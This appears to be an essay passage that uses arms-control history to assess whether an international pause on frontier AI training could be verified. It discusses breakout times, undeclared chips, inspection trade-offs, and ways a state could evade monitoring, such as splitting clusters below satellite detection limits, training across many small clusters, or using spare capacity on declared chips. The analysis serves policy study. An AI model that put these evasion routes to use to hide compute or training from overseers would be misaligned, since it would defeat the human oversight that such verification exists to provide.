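Almost every German government after the First World War wanted to undo parts of the Treaty of Versailles. Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, worked mainly through negotiation, while Hitler wanted to conquer territory in the east. The treaty restricted the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. It put no such limits on the victors, although the introduction to its military clauses described German disarmament as a step towards limits for everyone.

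Germany began to evade the Treaty of Versailles almost immediately. Its army trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union, and a front company in the Netherlands designed submarines for the navy. These breaches produced few weapons, but they preserved skills that later allowed Germany to rearm quickly.

Allied inspectors in Germany met constant obstruction and knew they were not seeing everything. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on Germany's secret work with the Soviet Union, and a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, denounced it in parliament. The German cabinet fell, but the training continued. The inspectors left the following month anyway, because the Allies were trying to improve relations with Stresemann's Germany and had already agreed to withdraw them.

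In March 1935 Hitler made Germany's secret rearmament public, announcing that the country had an air force and would use conscription to raise an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy protested jointly in April, and the League of Nations condemned Germany. Then, in June, Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which let Germany build a fleet with 35% of the tonnage of Britain's, and a higher percentage for submarines. Britain had agreed to a breach of the Treaty of Versailles, which it was supposed to uphold, without the consent of France or Italy. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the signing.

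Britain accepted the 35% ceiling because Germany was going to build a navy anyway, the Admiralty was also worried about Japan, and a ceiling was far better than a repeat of the naval race before 1914. Germany did stay below it until Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. This compliance mostly supports Gray, since German shipyards could hardly have reached 35% by then. But Germany cheated on the size of individual ships. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when the true figure was nearly 42,000, and British naval intelligence largely believed the declaration.

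Failing to detect the false tonnage mattered much less than failing to respond to open violations. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, the border region that the treaty had demilitarised, and the French army did not move against them. Dodge and Hochberg blame a lack of political will, which is true but incomplete. French commanders overestimated the force they would meet. Many people in Britain had also come to regard the treaty as unfair, and in December 1932 the main powers had accepted Germany's claim to equal rights in principle. The unequal terms gave German nationalists a grievance, as the naval ratio did in Japan, and also made the enforcers partly ashamed to enforce them.

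Versailles is the clearest historical support for Gray, but it is a poor guide to an AI treaty in one respect. The victors imposed it on a defeated Germany, whereas China would have to agree to any limit on its AI and would therefore need terms it preferred to the alternative.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of violating the ban could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, after officials concluded that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

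The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded its own programme around the time the convention took effect in 1975. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reconstruct in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), employed tens of thousands of people to work on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

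In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the US government raised the possibility that the Soviet Union had breached the Biological Weapons Convention, but the evidence was ambiguous, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Other governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect.

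Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Gorbachev about the Soviet biological weapons programme in private, because they did not want to weaken a leader who was ending the Cold War. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed to let American and British experts visit suspected sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The US government still maintains that Russia has an offensive programme.

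A cynical state might behave this way, but so might a frightened one. Some former Soviet participants later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but without inspections they had no way to find out. The lack of inspections is usually said to help cheats, but it also leaves an honest state unable to prove that it is honest.

The other parties badly misjudged the Soviet Union but suffered little harm as a result. American nuclear forces still deterred any Soviet attack, so the secret weapons were of little use to Moscow. In the earlier model of a security seeker's choice, the payoff from being exploited (*E*) was only slightly worse than the payoff from an open race (*R*). *E* would be much worse than *R* if the exploiting state had worked undetected on a superintelligence for fourteen years.

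### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, under inspections more intrusive than either had accepted before. Gorbachev was then turning the Soviet Union away from confrontation, so Gray could count the treaty as a product of better relations. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, after which each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

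In the 2000s Russia began to resent the treaty. China, Iran and Pakistan were free to build missiles that Russia could not, and in 2007 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would find it difficult to stay in unless other countries joined. He also complained more broadly about American dominance and the expansion of NATO. But a state content with the existing order could have made the same objection about China's missiles, and American officials later did.

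According to the US government, by about 2008 Russia was testing the 9M729, a cruise missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty because they could also fire cruise missiles. By 2017 Russia was deploying the 9M729. The Obama administration relied mainly on persuasion. The first Trump administration added some sanctions, then withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

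Trachtenberg says that the Russian violation led President Trump to withdraw. This was probably the main reason, though some American officials also wanted medium-range missiles to counter China's. American intelligence took some years to build a case, but did so before Russia had deployed many of the missiles. For several years after that, the United States had no response that changed Russian behaviour.

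Leaving the treaty was meant to punish Russia, but it also released Russia from the limit it had been breaking. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* describes the withdrawal as a further spur to the development of medium-range missiles. In November 2024, Russia fired one, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A threat to resume the race deters a state that would lose by racing, but not one that prefers the race, as in the deadlock game.

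### New START

Russia kept a different nuclear treaty during the same years, under the same leader. New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also gave each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Both met the limits by the deadline of February 2018. Russia had annexed Crimea four years earlier, and by the American account it was already deploying the 9M729, the missile that broke the other treaty.

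The terms of the two treaties probably explain why Russia treated them differently, since its aims cannot. New START capped the American forces that could destroy Russia, and it let Russian inspectors count the warheads on individual American missiles. The INF Treaty seemed one-sided to Moscow, since the United States could put its cruise missiles on ships and aircraft and had no hostile neighbours with missiles of the prohibited ranges. A revisionist state still weighs what it gives up under a limit against what it gets in return.

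New START mattered by the test proposed earlier, though a follower of Gray would be partly right to say that it lasted because neither side badly wanted more than 1,550 warheads. Without the treaty, the United States could have loaded hundreds of extra warheads onto the missiles it already had, and Russia had good reason to want to prevent that. Each side also learned things from inspections about the other's forces that it could not learn from satellites.

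The pandemic stopped inspections under the New START treaty in 2020. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Russia did this openly, so the breach was easy to detect. The United States responded by withholding its own data, but it was already imposing heavy sanctions on Russia over Ukraine and had few further penalties to threaten.

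American confidence in Russia's compliance declined without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the assessment in an official US report for 2024 that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it slightly. Any excess therefore seems to have been small, even during a major war.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. For the first time in decades, no legally binding limits applied to the two arsenals, and there were no active negotiations (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). A few days later Russia said it would stay within the old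 limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026, Fox News).

There are conflicting accounts of what has happened since then. Trump told the broadcaster Newsmax that he was negotiating with Russia and China about reducing nuclear arsenals, according to Kommersant's *Трамп*. But Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) quoted Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying in October that there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States. The newspaper added that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals.

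In November Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, Blinova (2026) writes in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A day after the article appeared, Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that nuclear arms control talks would resume, according to *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

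This ending only partly fits Gray's account. Russia blocked the inspections, and its offer to keep limits that nobody could check committed it to little. But the United States, which Trachtenberg calls a status quo power, declined to extend the numerical limits, largely because it wanted China included. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster if both sides began adding them.

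If both countries go well beyond 1,550 deployed warheads in the next few years, the treaty was holding them back, but if they stay near that number, Gray's followers will have a better case for calling it unimportant. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judges that both seem poised to deploy more.

### Noticing a breach and acting on it

In his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments were putting too much effort into catching violations and too little into deciding what they would do next. The model of a security seeker's choice combines detection and response in a single number, *d*, the chance of catching a cheat in time to fall back to an open race. It equals the chance of noticing the breach multiplied by the chance of acting on it soon enough. With the same stag hunt payoffs as before, weak detection is therefore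 as damaging as an equally weak response.

| Chance of noticing | Chance of acting in time | Combined chance (*d*) | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 33% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 76% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% | 19% | 80% |

German rearmament resembles the third row, since other countries noticed most of it and did little. The Soviet biological programme was closer to the fourth, though the gentle treatment of Gorbachev suggests that 95% would be too high. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why better surveillance would have barely helped France in 1936.

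Governments failed to act on violations for reasons that could easily recur with AI. They often wanted something else from the violator, such as Stresemann's cooperation or Gorbachev's survival. Sometimes the evidence was good enough to convince an intelligence agency but not a parliament or an ally. And when the only serious penalty was to abandon the treaty, they put it off. Trachtenberg repeats a complaint that Washington systematically delayed calling out Russian violations, and the history of the INF Treaty partly supports it, since the United States withdrew six years after its first protest to Moscow. At that pace, a state that needed two years to turn a forbidden AI model into a decisive advantage would finish long before anyone responded.

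### What enemies can agree on

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were about as bad as they ever became. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, a definition Perkovich still uses in *No Losers*. Enemies may both want to avoid a war that neither intends, whereas friendly states don't fear a surprise attack from each other. Hostility therefore makes cooperation more valuable as well as harder to achieve, but Gray's paradox accounts only for the difficulty.

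The aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis supports them. In October 1962 the superpowers came close to nuclear war, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, the shock made both see the need for dialogue. In 1963 they set up the hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Gray's supporters could fairly reply that a hotline limits no weapons and that both countries continued testing underground. Shared fear led the two countries to agree on measures against accidents and fallout, but it did not stop the arms race.

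Schelling and Halperin's argument applies to AI only if governments fear losing control of it. A state that wants to dominate its rivals can still fear a system that nobody controls, just as Soviet leaders who expected communism to triumph didn't want to die in an accidental war. But if its leaders think the danger is imaginary, they and their rivals have no common interest as a basis for mutual restraint.

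In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer distinguishes three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage. Schelling and Halperin advocated stability. People who seek advantage believe that aggressive states cause wars, and they want to compete through treaties that keep such states weaker than their peaceful rivals.

Maurer gives several possible reasons why the other side would sign such a treaty. A state might be tricked, or its leader might need a diplomatic success at home. Each side might gain a different advantage, as Japan and the United States did in the Washington Naval Treaty. Or the two might disagree about the future, so each expects the treaty to work in its favour.

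An AI agreement could be based on such a disagreement. American officials might sign a pause because they expect it to preserve their lead, while Chinese officials sign because they expect to use the time to build better chips. Both could comply for a while, but the agreement would be in trouble once one of them found out that it had guessed wrong.

### The missile-defence treaty

Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Within the Nixon administration, the State Department wanted to ban these defences because they might encourage a first strike. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviet one, and proposed 12 sites.

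Laird and Packard changed their minds because of Congress. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding just the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that the United States would not get its 12 sites soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviet negotiators insisted on equality, and Nixon accepted it. The treaty allowed two sites each, which the two governments later reduced to one.

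Laird and Packard still got some of what they wanted. The treaty permitted research and some testing, and it let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. Officials who thought missile defences were inherently dangerous could regard the limits as permanent, while Laird and Packard could treat them as a way to delay the Soviet Union until American technology and politics were ready.

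The treaty lasted for 30 years, including the very hostile early 1980s. Its importance is less certain. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976 because it wasn't worth the money, which suggests the limit mattered little. But in the 1980s the treaty restricted the Reagan administration's tests for its new missile-defence programme. It also gave the Soviet Union some assurance that the Americans would not suddenly deploy a national system.

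The Soviet Union kept broadly within the treaty's limits on defences while competing hard in weapons that it did not cover. Its greatest build-up of missiles that could destroy American ones came after the treaty, disappointing Americans who had expected Moscow to see less need for offensive missiles. Trachtenberg considers the treaty a failure for this reason, but it did not limit those missiles. A cap on the size of training runs could similarly push AI developers towards experiments.

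The Soviet Union did break the treaty in one important way, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. American intelligence found the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government claimed for years that it was for tracking satellites. The United States stayed in the treaty, kept pressing, and made the radar an obstacle to the new nuclear agreement that Moscow wanted. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach, and his government agreed to dismantle the radar. Gorbachev's wish for better relations helped a great deal. So did the radar's size and immobility, and because it was of little use until it was finished, the United States had years to object.

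The ABM Treaty ended because the United States used its withdrawal clause in 2002, when it had better technology and Russia was weak, not because a revisionist state broke out of it. Laird and Packard had foreseen something like this. Governments that worry about a rival's future aims should probably also consider how their own might change.

### Treaties that nobody signed

States chose to sign most of the arms treaties that historians can study, and they generally choose limits they expect to tolerate, so the record overstates how well arms limits hold. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply because their treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose that governments consider 100 possible limits, sign the 20 easiest and keep 18 of them. The observed compliance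 rate is 90%. Historians can't observe how the 80 unsigned limits would have fared, but if only a quarter of them would have held, the rate for all 100 would be 38%.

A pause on frontier AI would be one of the harder limits to maintain. The superpowers gave up biological weapons on paper when the Americans had decided they were of little use, and gave up missile defences when neither side could build effective ones. Frontier AI models are widely considered useful, so compliance with past treaties is better evidence that modest AI limits could hold than that a long pause could.

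The case for pessimism also suffers from selection bias. Critics of arms control often cite Versailles, but Germany accepted that treaty under duress, and limits accepted only under duress are unusually likely to fail. Treaties that prevent an arms race are also easily forgotten, because the weapons never appear.

A refusal to sign doesn't always mean the conflict is unbridgeable, either. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the technical problems are worth solving, and that this doesn't seem to be true today. But technical progress can change what a government is prepared to consider. In the 1950s the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union regarded them as spies. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries signed limits that neither would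 have trusted 15 years earlier. Relations had improved by then, as Gray would expect, but the Soviet Union was still a one-party state with global ambitions, and it was building missiles rapidly.

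## Whether a breach would be detected in time

Satellites can find a large AI data centre, as they can a missile silo, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A government would probably need access to its rival's buildings, chips or records to find out, and the rival might refuse even if it wasn't cheating.

### Inspections that reveal too much

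Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it. They also argue that if monitoring exposed every breach at once and the other side responded immediately, neither state would need to trust the other, and it wouldn't matter whether either was revisionist.

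Coe and Vaynman think inspections are rare because inspectors learn too much. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it gives the inspecting state a large military advantage. They call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement.

Their model shows how much monitoring the transparency requirement takes. Suppose a state has a probability *λ* of completing a secret weapon in any given period, and its rival has a probability *τ* of noticing an attempt that fails. Each attempt costs *k*. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under the punishment for cheating, and *S* is the largest reward that the rival could afford to offer for compliance. If both sides value the future almost as much as the present, a deal can deter cheating when

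[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, the right side equals 5, and *τ* has to be at least 17%. If spies and satellites have only a 10% chance of noticing a breach, they fall short of that threshold and the deal needs inspectors.

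A decisive strategic advantage could make *G* far larger. If *G* is 600, the right side rises to 59, while the left side can't exceed 20 even if the rival notices every failed attempt, because the state may succeed before the rival can react. Suppose the rival checks ten times as often, which cuts *λ* to 1% and *k* to 0.1 for each shorter period. The right side then falls to 5.9, and a 29% chance of noticing is enough. The numbers are invented, but they show why frequent checks may be more useful than very accurate ones.

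The security requirement, however, gives a state a reason to resist inspections. Suppose the same state would expect to win 40% of what is in dispute in a fight, and its rival offers it 45% to stay disarmed. Inspectors then discover weaknesses that cut its expected share to 25%. The rival could now lower its offer to 25%, and the state would have little choice but to accept. Inspections therefore create another commitment problem, and a state that foresees it will keep the inspectors out.

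Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction left other governments unsure that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany was still weaker. Spies could verify the naval limits without inspections by counting battleships, though the *Bismarck* shows that they were worse at judging their weight. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

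An AI agreement would face this trade-off because a register of a rival's data centres would also be a list of targets for sabotage. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, writes in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Daley adds that the monitor might learn how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. Even a government with entirely peaceful aims would want to protect all of this.

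### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Some technologies make the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Monitoring has to be more intrusive when the uses look alike, and intrusive monitoring exposes a great deal of unrelated information when the technology is deeply integrated. Cooperation is hardest when both are true.

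Daley illustrates Vaynman and Volpe's argument with missile silos and fermenters. A silo is large, stays in place and has one obvious purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may stand in a factory full of trade secrets. The argument helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, although governments also disagreed over export controls and the secrecy of their defensive research.

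Like fermenters, AI models are used by businesses everywhere and have both civilian and military uses, since the same model can serve a hospital and an army. Inspectors would probably fail if they had to separate military AI from civilian AI. A limit on training would be easier to check, because they would only have to tell training from inference, which is the running of a finished model to answer questions or do work. The chips for a frontier training run need a power supply and cooling equipment that are hard to conceal, so a data centre, like a silo, is hard to hide. But companies use the same chips for inference, so inspectors would still have to determine what the data centre was being used for, as they would with a fermenter.

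A limit on training operations also restricts the effort put into a model rather than the danger it poses. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured the neutrons from Soviet missiles' warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument can show, before an AI model causes harm, that it will. Inspectors could therefore count a model's training operations correctly and still be wrong about what it can do.

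### How long a cheat would need

An agreement gives adequate warning if detecting a breach, deciding how to respond, and responding take less time in total than the violator needs to gain a decisive lead. Some of these times can be estimated for AI.

Suppose a state hides 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they would take about 289 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the largest training run in estimates published by the research institute Epoch AI as of September 2025. If other states need 180 days to detect the run, decide and respond, their response would come 109 days before the run finished. But if training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run started then would reach the same result in about 96 days, and the response would come 84 days after it finished.

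Several of these inputs are now out of date. The chip speed is roughly what Nvidia's 2022 H100 achieves in practice, and newer chips are about two and a half times as fast. The largest training runs have also grown. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip delivered 10¹⁵ operations a second, five months of training would come to at least 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. This is an outsider's estimate of a figure OpenAI keeps secret, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

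| 50,000 hidden chips and their target | Days with current methods | Days if 3 times as efficient | Days if 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips, largest run known in 2025 | 289 | 96 | 29 |
| Newer chips, largest run known in 2025 | 116 | 39 | 12 |
| Newer chips, Astra's estimated training | 301 | 100 | 30 |
| Newer chips, ten times Astra's training | 3,009 | 1,003 | 301 |

Faster chips and a harder target almost cancel out, so the third row is similar to the first. Training efficiency matters most and is the least certain input. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 60, the 289 days would shrink to five.

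The first three rows probably overstate the danger in one respect. A state that secretly reproduced Astra would only have matched a model that the United States already had. The other parties would keep their existing models during a pause, so taking the lead would require a considerably better one. If that means ten times the training compute, a 180-day response would be quick enough even after a tenfold gain in efficiency. A follower might still value secret parity, particularly if its rival believed the follower was years behind.

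A pause might also slow gains in efficiency, because they come from research that an agreement could restrict. A party that cheated would then have to make its own discoveries with a small secret team. But it could continue training a model it already had, or use that model to speed up the research. An essay on LessWrong, *AI Breakout Time*, argues that each new frontier model shortens the work of building its successor, so a pause that starts at a higher level of capability leaves less time to stop a violator. If the essay is right, delaying an agreement would make it harder to verify.

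The response has to come before training ends, not just before the violator uses the model. Barnett notes that a model which takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A state that had finished training could copy the model to dozens of places, and nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. In Daley's view, a system that finds a forbidden run only after training has ended provides information but no warning. Governments may get some warning before training begins, because the violator first has to obtain the chips and find a supply of power, and either may attract attention.

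### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, which their employer, the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long regarded as a threat to human survival. The draft sets limits far below the frontier. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. The 50,000 older chips in the example would exceed that limit within 14 hours but would need most of a year to match the largest run known in 2025. A low limit therefore gives inspectors a long time to detect a breach before it produces a lead.

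To enforce the limits, member states would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new chips from the factory. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these chips, because nobody can yet check their use reliably from a distance.

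A cluster of 16 chips is harmless today because, at the speed assumed above, it would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if methods became three times as efficient each year, then five years from now the same chips could produce the same result in about a week. Average rates can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

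They therefore also want to restrict research, which is probably the most controversial part of the plan. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so member states would interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for any who suddenly disappeared into secret work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only familiar methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest somebody had broken the research rules. A state could evade some of these checks by asking loyal scientists to keep a secret, as the Soviet Union did for years with biological weapons.

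A party could also train one model across many small clusters. A thousand permitted clusters would contain 16,000 chips and cost around $500 million. If training over the internet were as efficient as in one building, they would match the largest run known in 2025 in about two and a half years. Distributed training still loses some efficiency, but researchers are working on it. Barnett, who also helped to write the draft agreement, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a capable state might evade the providers.

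Inspectors can't prevent a state from breaking the agreement openly. Suppose it expels them and seizes a million newer chips that had been doing permitted work under their supervision. These chips could perform ten times the computation estimated for Astra's training in about 150 days, while the 50,000 hidden chips would need more than eight years. Other states would detect the breach immediately, but they would have to agree on a response and carry it out within five months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that keeping the chips makes breakout too quick. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout to a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of its current AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on verification and the will to enforce the rules.

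### Finding undeclared chips

Monitoring declared chips doesn't help much if a state has enough undeclared ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that most attention has gone to checking chips that inspectors already know about. They think inspectors could still check known chips and track new ones even if dangerous training came to require far fewer chips, but that the search for hidden chips would fail first.

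Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The 50,000 older chips would need about 50 megawatts, so a single site would be easy to spot. Splitting them across six sites of about 8,300 chips each could keep every site below the limit, though training would be somewhat less efficient. Analysts would then have to distinguish those sites from many ordinary buildings that also use a lot of electricity.

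Koopmanschap and Barten report that when Epoch AI tried to map the world's frontier AI chips, it located the sites of only 15% of about 20.2 million, although it looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources. It did much better with ownership, tracing 15.7 million chips to particular companies and another 1.12 million to China. It attributed the remaining 3.4 million or so to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. An intelligence agency would presumably find more than Epoch did, but the 50,000 chips in the example are only about 0.25% of the world's total, so it would have to account for nearly every chip.

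New chips are much easier to track because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers. Even so, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If that is true, Huawei hid its purchase of 40 times as many chips as in the example while the US government was trying to stop such sales.

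Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use such reports to show they hadn't diverted chips to forbidden buyers. A US Senate bill of 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require periodic location checks for exported chips. The method works best for owners who want to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues point out that others could decline to update the chip's software.

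Chips hidden before an agreement starts may be the hardest problem. Barnett warns that states which expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that many would not want to open their military data centres. Both a revisionist planning to cheat and a security seeker afraid of being cheated would have reason to hide chips, so an inspector who found an undeclared store would have caught a breach but learned little about its motive.

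### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner for a record of the work done on them and repeat a random sample of it on equipment they trust. If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the owner could cheat without falsifying any entries, by doing all the declared work and training a forbidden model on the leftover capacity.

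*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes three ways to make checks strict enough, and its author thinks at least one is necessary. The first is for chips to prove that more than 95% of their computation went on declared work. The second is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would repeatedly erase a half-trained model. The third is to recompute the chips' outputs so carefully that less than 0.01% of the outputs' capacity could carry hidden messages. This would hinder secret training because chips that train a model together have to exchange data. The author knows of no prototype that achieves any of the three.

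Even a 95% standard might not be enough for a very large owner. The remaining 5% of a million chips is equivalent to 50,000 chips, as many as in the example, though they would be scattered over many machines and probably harder to use. A government that trusted the checks would be allowing a hidden cluster of roughly the size it feared. A stricter standard would leave less room for a breach, but might slow the permitted work and reveal more about it.

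Inspectors may also have to examine permitted work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes the ability to restrict training from the ability to restrict inference (running a model) and post-training (further training that adapts a finished model). If a model can already do AI research, a ban on training won't stop it from finding better methods while it appears to serve customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using automated classifiers to read what people ask such models and what the models produce. This would expose a great deal of private and commercial information. It would also work only if the classifiers covered nearly all the relevant chips, since running a model takes so few, and it would miss any secret data centre.

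### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed building the limit into the chips. Their "hardwired pause" would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the chips could also block any model that hadn't passed safety tests.

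The plan partly addresses open breakout. As the old chips wore out, a state that expelled its inspectors would have fewer machines for training. It could start making training chips again, but that would take time and its rivals would see it happening. The factories would still be running, though, so the delay would probably be much shorter than if the world had dismantled them.

Three of the researchers argue in Mint that the supply chain makes such a rule enforceable. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine fills 20 lorries and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. China has tried for years to build the whole chain at home, and Fithian thinks it has come closer than anyone else but still has a long way to go. But several of these bottlenecks are in countries allied with the United States, so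 Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask who would control them during the pause.

At least one inference-only chip already exists. The start-up Taalas has built the HC1, which permanently encodes a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in its circuits. The company claims the chip runs the model about 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but AI Central's *Hardwired* noted in March 2026 that nobody had published an independent test. The chip is a long way from frontier scale. At four bits each, its 8 billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would need about 250 chips of that capacity. The HC1 has room for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so even a hardwired model isn't entirely fixed.

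Until the new chips replaced the old ones, the plan would depend on the verification methods described above. Its supporters want a register of nearly all training-capable chips, and Fithian is confident that one is possible because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities. That should work well for companies, but it is less reassuring when a government wants to hide its own chips, since it can tell its tax officials to ignore them.

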